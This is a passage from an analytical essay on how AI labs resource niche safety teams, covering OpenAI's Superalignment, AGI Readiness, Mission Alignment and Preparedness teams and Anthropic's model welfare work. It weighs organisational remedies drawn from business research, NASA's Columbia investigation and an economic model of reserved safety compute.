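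For the power view, the important date is November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, not May 2024, when he resigned. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble over compute got worse after the board crisis, as the power view predicts. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Farrow and Marantz's report supports that account, since it says Murati told Leike to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, even a co-founder in good standing had been unable to get the team the compute the company had promised.

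Both accounts could be accurate if the team was short of compute from the start and got even less after November. Sutskever's support probably mattered a great deal if the team's share fell from 5% in the autumn to 1% in the spring, and hardly at all if it stayed at 1% or 2%. OpenAI does not appear to have released the quarterly figures. Because the company sets compute budgets quarterly, Sutskever had only one or two rounds to argue for the team before he lost his position.

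The commercial view also explains most of this. McGrew and Murati had to find processors for products as well as research, and a team with a claim on a fifth of the processors competed directly for them. If demand for ChatGPT rose over that winter, the shortage would have worsened under any sponsor. The size view fits least well, because OpenAI's leaders announced the team publicly and considered its requests before refusing them, so they did not overlook it for being small.

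### The leaders' reply and the wider pledge

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a public post. They thanked him, said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and described an approach based on close feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theories about how to make future models safe to testing the models then in development.

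That is a serious argument for using the compute elsewhere, and it would suggest that OpenAI was setting priorities sensibly. But it misdescribes the team's work if it treats it as mainly theoretical. OpenAI said at the launch that researchers could study many of the problems through experiments on existing models, and the team's December paper reported such experiments. The disagreement was more about which models to worry about than about whether to test them. Altman and Brockman also did not explain why the company had promised the compute ten months earlier.

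That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honour the pledge and, failing that, what percentage of its computing resources went to AI safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

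OpenAI had some basis for saying that the compute never belonged to one team. In its 2023 announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment, and described its work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of ChatGPT as additional work already under way. Counting that work towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. A lab that already used 15% of its July 2023 compute for it would need only another 5%, and could stop working on superintelligence alignment altogether and still meet its target.

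The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as it now describes it. To check, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it has devoted to safety since then, and how it defined safety.

### Two more closures at OpenAI

OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. One of the team's concerns was that a few companies could come to control most of the world's AI capability. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team. It gave the members a chance to find other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do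 the work she wanted, so she left.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness to support their claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The newspaper also says she learned at that time that Superalignment would close, although it had closed in May. Her account of her own choice is still useful, because an employer can offer everyone on a team a job and yet end the team's work. The problem she describes had no obvious customer, and research on whether a few AI companies are becoming too powerful could even embarrass the company that pays for it.

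The Mission Alignment team was smaller, with seven employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had transferred them to other teams. Despite its name, the team does not seem to have done mainly technical alignment research. Platformer describes its purpose as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but later coverage, such as Panda's (2026) *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, does not dispute the basic facts.

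Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. If Altman counts as its sponsor, the team closed while its sponsor was still running the company, which the power view does not easily explain. But a chief executive can announce a team without arguing for it in later budget rounds. Murati said on the day of the announcement that she was leaving OpenAI, and it is not public whether she or anyone else had planned to look after the team. The size view explains this closure better than it explains Superalignment's, since a large company can easily reassign seven people who have no product. The commercial view predicts the same result for a different reason.

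Some of the work may have continued. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, and in May 2026 he testified that he worked on deploying future AI safely and keeping the world safe from it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The closure changed little beyond the organisation chart if his six colleagues kept helping him, but it left one person doing the work of seven if they moved to unrelated jobs.

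### AI welfare at Anthropic

Anthropic's work on AI welfare started with one person and has lasted. Kyle Fish joined the company in mid-September 2024 to investigate whether people might have moral obligations to AI systems and what companies should do about it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2025, describes him as the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on AI welfare. Anthropic published its first formal statement on the subject, *Exploring model welfare*, in April 2025, and *Anthropic's Model Welfare Initiative* still described the work as a research programme in May 2026.

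The current size of Anthropic's model welfare effort is unclear. *Kyle Fish*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives his title as "Model Welfare Lead", which suggests that he leads other people. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a forum post by an outsider, refers to a team dedicated to model welfare. Neither gives a headcount, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

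A lone researcher would normally be below the minimum workable size, but Fish joined Anthropic's alignment science team, so he could presumably use its tools and ask its other researchers for help without persuading the company to set up a new group. According to the forum post, Anthropic also works with Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that Fish co-founded before he joined, to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being. A salary and some interviews with a model cost a large lab very little and take almost no compute from its products.

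Neither the size view nor the commercial view explains why Anthropic hired Fish. On the size view, a growing lab would lose interest in an effort this small, and on the commercial view it would never have started one, though it might have expected some benefit in recruitment or publicity. The values of the company's founders and employees seem a better explanation. An executive may also have protected the budget, but no public account appears to name one, so the case doesn't show what happens when a sponsor leaves.

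The effort also hasn't lasted very long. It had run for about 20 months by May 2026, while Mission Alignment lasted roughly 16. A comparison in the summer of 2025 would have found both still running.

### Preparedness without a permanent head

OpenAI's Preparedness team comes closest to being a second survivor, although it is clearer that OpenAI kept the work than that it kept the team. Since late 2023, the team's job has been to track and reduce catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models, including their possible use in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following year and became, by his own description, an intern on a healthcare team at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*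 reported Candela's change of role after he announced it on LinkedIn.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, some focusing on model capabilities and others on tests or safeguards. The company had put governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework on the day Obsolete asked for comment. It has also continued to write safety reports for its major launches, as David Robinson's account of his job confirms.

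Two heads left the role in under a year and the function survived, which suggests that it did not depend on either of them, though someone more senior may have been its real sponsor. OpenAI has committed to testing models for these dangers before release, so launches depend on the work. The function's survival is therefore likely on the commercial view. It is also likely on Hickson's version of the power view, because a unit that can delay a launch has power whoever runs it.

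Spreading the work over several teams may still have weakened it, because embedded staff can miss dangers that no product group has noticed. The reports do not give headcounts from before and after the change, so staffing could have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the three had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

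The three safety researchers OpenAI fired believe it dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell who is right.

The dispute is about information and trust, not budgets, so it is not a case of a lab closing a team or denying it resources. It bears on resourcing only indirectly, because Korbak and Balesni had both worked on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that it continues to invest "significant resources" in the subject but gives no staff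 numbers. If OpenAI hires replacements to do the same work, the dismissals will not have changed how much of it gets done.

### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the dismissals and gives the best available information on the other five cases.

| Team | Size | Sponsor | Commercial use | Outcome | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI | About 25 at closure | Sutskever, until November 2023 | Little, apart from retaining staff | Closed in May 2024 after ten months | Power or commercial |
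| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Not public | Not known | None obvious | Closed around the end of 2024 | Commercial |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | 7 | Possibly Altman, who stayed | None obvious | Closed in early 2026 after about 16 months | Size or commercial |
| Preparedness, OpenAI | Not public | Not known; two heads left the role | High, because launches need its tests | Work continued across several teams | Commercial or power |
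| AI welfare, Anthropic | 1 at first; present size not public | Not known | Little | Still running in May 2026 | Founders' and employees' values |

Commercial use predicts which safety work survived better than team size does. No product depended on the work of the three teams that closed, and the work needed for launches survived. Larger teams did not always last longer, since the effort that began with one person outlasted a team of 25. A sponsor may have mattered in every case, but one can be identified with any confidence only for Superalignment.

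AI welfare is the exception to the commercial pattern, perhaps partly because it costs little. Superalignment had a claim on processors that other executives wanted, while Fish's work did not compete for anyone's budget. Leaders who would not give up a fifth of their compute for safety might willingly pay for one unusual researcher. But low cost cannot be enough on its own, because a team of seven that promoted the company's mission was presumably cheap too.

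The teams were also at different companies, with all the closures at OpenAI and the one surviving effort with little commercial use at Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders may care more about such work, in which case the kind of team would not explain the different outcomes. Evidence of how OpenAI treated an AI welfare researcher, or how Anthropic treated a small team that asked for a fifth of the company's compute, would help separate the two explanations.

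### Why the sample is weak

These teams are known because reporters covered what happened to them, and reporters are more likely to cover a closure than a small team that keeps its budget. Suppose a lab has 20 small safety teams and closes three of them (15%) over two years. If the press covers every closure but only two of the 17 surviving teams, readers will know of five teams, three of which (60%) closed. The real closure rate at OpenAI could therefore be far lower than the rate among the teams that made the news.

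Fast-growing companies also reorganise often, and a seven-person payments team could be merged into a larger group without press coverage. Showing that OpenAI treats safety teams worse than others would require comparing their closure rate with that of equally small teams in research, engineering and sales. However, the sample leaves out problems for which nobody ever approved a team, so closures will understate neglect if it mostly takes that form.

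Much of the evidence about motives comes from people who had left or had lost an argument. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing jobs or equity, and staff who agreed with how the compute was allocated had less reason to talk to a reporter. Several of Kahn's sources said the team got far less than 20%, and this is convincing because they said it independently of the later *New Yorker* sources. They may have been less reliable about why executives refused, since they didn't make the decision.

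A team's work can also continue after the team is closed. Goldman and Kahn cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold Superalignment into its broader research. Some of the 25 people may have kept working on the old problem in their new jobs. Tech Brew mentions that when the *New Yorker* asked to speak to people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This is poor evidence that nobody was doing the work, because the representative may not have known the term. OpenAI's research leaders also point to numerous posts on the company's alignment blog.

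A better check, which anyone could do, would trace where the researchers on Superalignment's December 2023 paper worked over the next two years and what they published. If most stayed at OpenAI and kept writing about how to supervise stronger models, the closure was largely administrative. If they stayed but moved to product research, OpenAI kept the staff and dropped the problem. If they left and continued the work elsewhere, the closure moved the research out of OpenAI without ending it. Anthropic did take up the same question in its 2026 study of agents that improved weak-to-strong supervision.

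## Whether separate units, outside organisations or reserved budgets do better

The safety teams that OpenAI closed all depended on executives who could move their staff or refuse their requests for compute. A lab could protect such teams by putting them in an autonomous unit with its own budget and reporting line. Outside organisations could do the work instead. The lab, or a government that regulates it, could also reserve a share of staff or compute for safety.

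### Separate units with shared leadership

Christensen's advice to give small opportunities to small organisations rests mainly on case histories. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) compared separate units with other arrangements across 35 attempts to launch a breakthrough product or service, made by 15 business units in nine industries. They judged each attempt by its commercial results or by whether the company applied what it had learned.

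| Where the project sat | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About 25% |
| In a cross-departmental team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| In an independent unit without support from the hierarchy | 4 | None |
| In an independent unit tied into senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

O'Reilly and Tushman call a company with the last arrangement "ambidextrous", because it can run its old business while building a new one. The unit chooses its own staff, pay and working habits, so the old business's routines don't take over. Senior executives make sure the unit can still use the parent's money and expertise. The four unsupported units were also independent, and all failed. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that separation does little good unless somebody senior makes sure the unit keeps getting resources.

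*USA Today* tried both kinds of independent unit. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, let Lorraine Cichowski build USAToday.com on a different floor with staff from outside the paper. Other executives saw the site as a competitor and shared little with it. By the end of the decade it was making a small profit, but it was short of cash and losing talented people. Cichowski wanted to separate it completely. Curley instead replaced her with an executive who supported sharing news between the paper, the site and television. Curley kept the three operations physically apart, had their heads meet every day, and tied executives' bonuses to the growth of all three.

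Curley changed the site's leader, the bonuses and several senior executives at about the same time as the structure, so it is hard to say which change helped. Eight projects in the study moved to the ambidextrous arrangement partway through, and seven of them then did much better. But companies tend to reorganise projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Three projects moved the other way and two of them got much worse, which chance recovery doesn't explain. O'Reilly and Tushman also drew their 35 attempts from only 15 business units, so the attempts were not fully independent.

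They found that projects inside the ordinary departments did as well as the ambidextrous ones only when the new product was meant to replace an existing one. By analogy, researchers who want to replace a training method in a lab's flagship model may do best inside the team that trains that model. Research on how groups of agents behave has no existing team to join, so it would gain more from a separate unit.

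A new business can eventually pay for itself, whereas a niche safety team will need its parent company's money for as long as it exists. The team's protection therefore has to last longer than the five years or so that a new product might need.

The study's other main example shows how an autonomous unit can hurt small projects. In 1991 Glenn Bradley, president of the contact lens maker Ciba Vision, set up independent units for new products and manufacturing processes. To pay for six large projects, he cancelled dozens of small ones on conventional lenses. Annual sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion in ten years, so he was probably right. But the head of a separate safety unit could likewise close every team of eight to fund one large programme.

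Bradley also gave each unit its own research, finance and marketing staff. A team of eight can't support that much administration. A lab could instead put five such teams into one unit of 40, provided the head of the unit judged each team by its work on its own problem and did not merge them into whichever project looked most impressive.

### How NASA paid for its safety staff

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

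NASA's shuttle programme paid for most of the safety staff who checked it. A programme's own budget determined how much safety work it could "buy" from the safety office at one of NASA's centres. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this arrangement hampered the safety staff's status as independent advisers, because their livelihoods depended on the managers they were checking. Safety staff attended the main meetings about the foam strike on Columbia but were largely silent.

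NASA had known about this weakness for years. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but the safety staff at its centres still got most of their money from the programmes. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended paying them centrally, but NASA had still not done so when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003.

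The foam resembled a niche problem. Pieces had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to think of the strikes as a maintenance matter. NASA's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, including 4,222 that it classed as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew. Managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA had also formally analysed the hazard of debris strikes. A public list of a lab's safety problems would therefore not be enough on its own, because managers can list a danger and still ignore it.

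### Independence and influence

Central funding alone would not have solved NASA's problem. The Board also found that the agency's system safety engineers, who study how hazards arise across a whole vehicle, worked apart from the mainstream engineers and had too little influence to affect the design. When safety staff challenged a decision in committee, the other side almost always had more information and better means of analysis. NASA's safety staff therefore had neither financial independence from the programme nor close contact with its engineering.

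A safety team is useful only if it reports the faults it finds and engineers then act on its reports. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of faults that get fixed. These numbers are invented:

| Arrangement | Faults the team reports | Reports engineers act on | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product group pays for the team | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| The team is separate and has no authority | 100% | 20% | 20% |
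| Headquarters pays, and the team can delay a release | 90% | 70% | 63% |

Safety staff who work beside engineers keep quiet about faults that would annoy whoever pays them. Moving the staff to a separate building solves this, but the engineers then stop listening to them. This trade-off exists only when the staff's influence depends on working close to the engineers, and formal authority can partly replace that closeness.

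Following that logic, the Board recommended an engineering authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. One of the Board's models was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the engineers in charge of technical requirements are responsible for safety, and program managers can't overrule them to save money.

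Naval Reactors also trains its people intensively and keeps its director for at least eight years, so its record is not evidence that any single feature works. The Board chose it as an example of success and did not look for agencies that had the same structure and failed.

The business and NASA evidence conflict on shared incentives. *USA Today* and Ciba Vision tied managers' bonuses to the results of the whole company so that they would help one another. But a head of safety whose bonus rises with the lab's sales has a reason to approve a launch. A lab can therefore give its head of safety a seat in senior management, which worked for the companies O'Reilly and Tushman studied, but it should not tie that person's bonus to company results.

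The power to delay a release mostly helps teams whose work is relevant to that release. Researchers who study AI welfare or build model organisms rarely have a result due before a particular launch, so this power would do little for them. Funding from outside the product groups and a rule requiring a named executive to respond to their findings in writing would help more.

### The case for outside organisations

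An outside group can choose a problem that earns the labs nothing, and its work doesn't compete with a flagship model for staff. Charities and governments can pay for such work, as Britain's ARIA did with safety by design. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a forum post from the consultancy AE, argues for starting companies. It advises people to pick one small part of the alignment problem, build a business around it, and widen their aims later. It argues that investors have more money than donors and that a company soon learns from its customers whether its work is useful. AE has an interest in this conclusion, because it hopes to launch such companies and invites investors to contact it.

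The argument works best when a start-up could sell the solution, as with tools for monitoring agents. Nobody is waiting to buy research on AI welfare, so a start-up that needs sales will avoid it, as a profit-driven lab would. One of the post's suggestions, a purchase guarantee, would help here. A funder would promise to buy a solution if somebody produced one, but would have to be able to describe the solution beforehand. That might be feasible for a test of collusion between agents, but not yet for AI welfare.

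*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* acknowledges that a safety company may drift into making models more capable, lend its name to unsafe products, or settle for methods that suit today's models but will fail on stronger ones. On the first risk, it argues that so many people already work on capabilities that a few more would make almost no difference. It also cites AE's own survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities.

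The survey shows that researchers tolerate the risk, which doesn't mean the risk is small. The reply about numbers also addresses only part of the harm. If a company of eight people gives up multi-agent safety to build better agents, its contribution to capabilities may be negligible, but multi-agent safety loses eight of the very few people working on it.

The post itself raises a doubt about whether investors would push founders towards the same fashionable ideas or let them pursue different ones, which matters directly for niche problems. AE is optimistic but has no data.

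### Access to models and adoption of results

Outside organisations have only the access that labs give them. That is often enough to build model organisms, but not to study how a lab's newest agents behave in groups. Even in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards.

A good result also has no effect until a lab uses it. For nearly two decades, outsiders advised NASA to make its safety staff independent, and NASA did not do so. Outsiders can be wrong too. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's work. In 1996 the panel concluded that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another review team found that the drive to cut costs was eroding the shuttle programme's ability to manage risk.

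The Aerospace Corporation had more success. This government-funded research centre checks Air Force rockets from design onwards and writes a formal letter before each launch verifying that the rocket is ready. The Air Force doesn't have to be persuaded to read the results, because the letter is part of the launch process. According to the Board, rockets launched with this check had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credits Aerospace with the difference, but military and commercial launches may also differ in their rockets, budgets and payloads.

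Aerospace had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could argue with contractors on equal terms. A non-profit with eight people can't do that with an AI lab on every aspect of a model, but it might on one narrow problem if labs had to obtain its verdict before a release.

### When outside work replaces a lab's own

A lab may respond to outside research by doing less itself. In the earlier formula, a profit-driven lab wants total spending on a problem to reach *s* × *V*, the share of the benefit it captures times the size of the problem. Suppose outsiders spend *g* on the same problem and publish results that are just as useful to the lab. The lab then spends only

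*x* = *s* × *V* − *g*

and nothing at all if *g* is larger than *s* × *V*.

Without outside funding, the lab in the earlier example spends $2 million on the problem that harms people outside its customer base. If a charity gives $1 million to outside researchers, the lab cuts its own spending to $1 million, and the total stays at $2 million. If the charity gives $5 million, the lab stops spending and the total rises to $5 million, an increase of $3 million.

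If the lab was spending nothing, perhaps because $2 million could not support a workable team, every dollar from the charity adds to the total. Outside funders therefore get the most for their money on problems that labs ignore completely, and the least on problems where labs would have acted anyway. In practice, outside money rarely replaces a lab's own spending so exactly. A published method can also give a lab a reason to hire people to apply it.

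NASA's experience suggests that outsourcing can also do slower harm by eroding an organisation's own expertise. When the agency gave shuttle operations to one main contractor in 1996, it also transferred much of the responsibility for safety and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspections. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA came to rely on the contractor to find and fix problems. A charity's grant to a university is different, because the lab is not paying someone to take over one of its duties. But a lab with no specialist of its own in multi-agent safety could be unable to tell good outside work from bad. Keeping even one or two such specialists would prevent that at little cost.

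### What the new research companies chose

If size were the main obstacle, the many researchers who recently left large labs to found small ones should be taking up niche problems. *The Economist* counted 29 AI research companies, or neolabs, founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, as Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, so most were not yet under pressure from customers.

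These companies' stated aims are mostly very large. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after his time on the Superalignment team, has raised about $8 billion and describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and sells a service for customising models. Singh sees safety as a common theme among these companies, but making superintelligence as a whole safe is not a niche problem.

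Their funding helps to explain this. The 29 companies raised an average of about $790 million each, enough to pay a team of eight for almost a century if a researcher costs $1 million a year. Investors who put in such sums expect a company that could become enormous, much as Hewlett-Packard's executives expected $150 million a year from Kittyhawk. So a company with 50 employees and a billion dollars needs a large market as much as a large company does.

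Other observers see the companies the same way. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the investment firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 of them and $40 billion over three years, and defines them by their pursuit of long-term technical breakthroughs. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, assessed six of the companies as challengers in the race to artificial general intelligence and rated their chances low.

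These counts cover companies that raised a lot of money to do ambitious research. They would miss a three-person non-profit that studies AI welfare, so they can't rule out that some small groups choose niche problems. Conjecture, a start-up that Singh describes alongside the neolabs, has at least worked on a narrower idea, a design that limits what an AI system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow. The figures do show that independence from a large employer is not enough to lead a group to niche problems. A small organisation will take on a small problem only if its funders will accept a small result, which some donors and government agencies will and most venture investors won't.

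### Gan's model of reserved compute

A reserved share works by taking safety resources out of the regular budget round. If a lab has promised safety 15% of its compute for two years, the safety teams don't have to defend their requests every quarter, and executives can't borrow their processors for urgent projects. The promise has to be specific and enforceable, unlike OpenAI's pledge of 20% to its Superalignment team, which never received it. It also needs auditors who can tell safety work from other research.

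*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of how large a reserved share should be and where that compute should come from. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, which get 50%, 5% and 45% in the reference case. The model covers 18 months in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that stronger AI speeds up research. Gan defines a catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

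Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the chance of a catastrophe in any month is

hazard = (danger at the current level of capability + danger from the latest advance) × *e*^(−*S*)

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves every later hazard, so safety work done early protects the whole period that follows. Half of the learning comes free, for example from watching models in use. The rest grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Compared with the reference case, a safety share *s* multiplies the speed of learning by

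½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Progress may fall at most 12 months behind the reference case, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, using the full allowance raises safety's share of compute from 5% to about 15% and lowers customers' share to 35%. Learning speeds up by 36%. By the end of the period, the monthly hazard is about 43% lower than it would have been, and the overall probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

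Better timing also helps, though less than the larger share does. In Gan's best version, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and gradually drops back to 5% by halfway through the rise in capability. The probability then falls to 51%, and no capability arrives late. Customers lose little by giving up compute early, because the models are weaker then and there is less compute in total.

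These percentages are outputs of a calibrated scenario, not measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The policy cuts the total hazard by about half in both cases, and the starting figure only determines how high the resulting probabilities are. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%, a target also based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. He writes that matching this target does not validate the model's assumptions about hazard.

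Gan's results depend heavily on some of those assumptions. In the baseline, safety knowledge keeps its full value as models become more capable, and the danger ends when the 18 months are over. If the danger continues afterwards, the probability of a catastrophe stays above 99% under one of the fixed rules Gan tests. The model also assumes that the lab has no interests of its own and obeys the rule exactly, and that regulation doesn't change how much compute the lab owns.

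Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on details that outsiders can partly check. Taking it from customers is better when they would soon get all the processors that capability research no longer needed at the end of the period. Taking it from capability research is better when that research already uses most of the compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. In the model, cutting capability research becomes the better choice when research's share of compute reaches about 64%. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

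### Why an overall floor can miss small problems

Gan's model treats safety knowledge as a single stock, so an hour of compute adds the same amount whether researchers use it to study jailbreaks or collusion between agents. The model, or a rule based on it, could therefore help a lab decide how much to spend on safety in total, but not how to divide the money among problems.

Suppose the invented lab has 400 safety staff: 200 on jailbreaks, 120 on interpretability, 80 on safety evaluations and nobody on multi-agent safety, which accounts for 2% of the lab's weighted risk. A new law requires 600 safety staff. The lab's managers comply by expanding each existing team by half, to 300, 180 and 120, which still leaves nobody on multi-agent safety.

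With logarithmic returns, eight people on multi-agent safety would produce a benefit of 0.02 × ln 8, or about 0.042. Moving them from the other teams would reduce the benefit of those teams' work by 0.98 × ln(600/592), or about 0.013. The gain would be about three times the loss, but managers comply with the floor whether or not they make the move. The extra 200 people do reduce risk on the large problems, but the law has no effect on multi-agent safety.

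A floor can even reduce the number of staff working on some problems. If the law defines safety as preventing harm to people, research on AI welfare would not count towards the 600, and a manager short of the target could meet it by moving the AI welfare staff to work on jailbreaks.

Reserving a minimum share of staff for every problem would fix the example but would not work for long. A lab that reserved 2% of its staff for each of 50 problems would have nobody left to allocate by judgement. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a problem, and a danger that researchers noticed after the list was complete would start with no staff.

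### A fund open to any employee

Instead of a floor, the lab could set aside a small fund that any employee could apply to. Reserving 2% of its original 400 safety staff's time would provide eight person-years a year, enough for 32 projects in which one person spends three months on a neglected problem. Applicants would write directly to a selection panel, so no middle manager would have to risk their reputation on the idea. The lab would not have to estimate a problem's importance in advance, because each project would be meant to find that out.

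Such a fund is a more open version of OpenAI's flexible compute pools. No frontier lab appears to have published results from one, so the case for these funds is based on reasoning rather than evidence.

A reserved budget that researchers apply for could fail in several ways. Researchers whose promotion depends on the next launch won't apply, and managers may not release those who do. If the heads of the large teams make up the panel, they will tend to approve smaller versions of their own work, and a proposal on AI welfare may embarrass them. The lab could reduce these problems by guaranteeing successful applicants time for the work, putting some outsiders on the panel, and choosing at random among the proposals that pass a basic check.

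Funding projects beyond the first three months is harder. Suppose four of the 32 projects each turn up a danger that deserves a team of at least five people. Those teams would need at least 20 people, but the fund has only eight person-years. They would have to move into the main budget, where the same executives would weigh them against products and larger programmes. To protect them, the lab could commit in advance to giving any project that achieves a stated result five approved openings and the necessary compute for two years. Any executive who wanted to withdraw these sooner would have to explain why in writing to the board.
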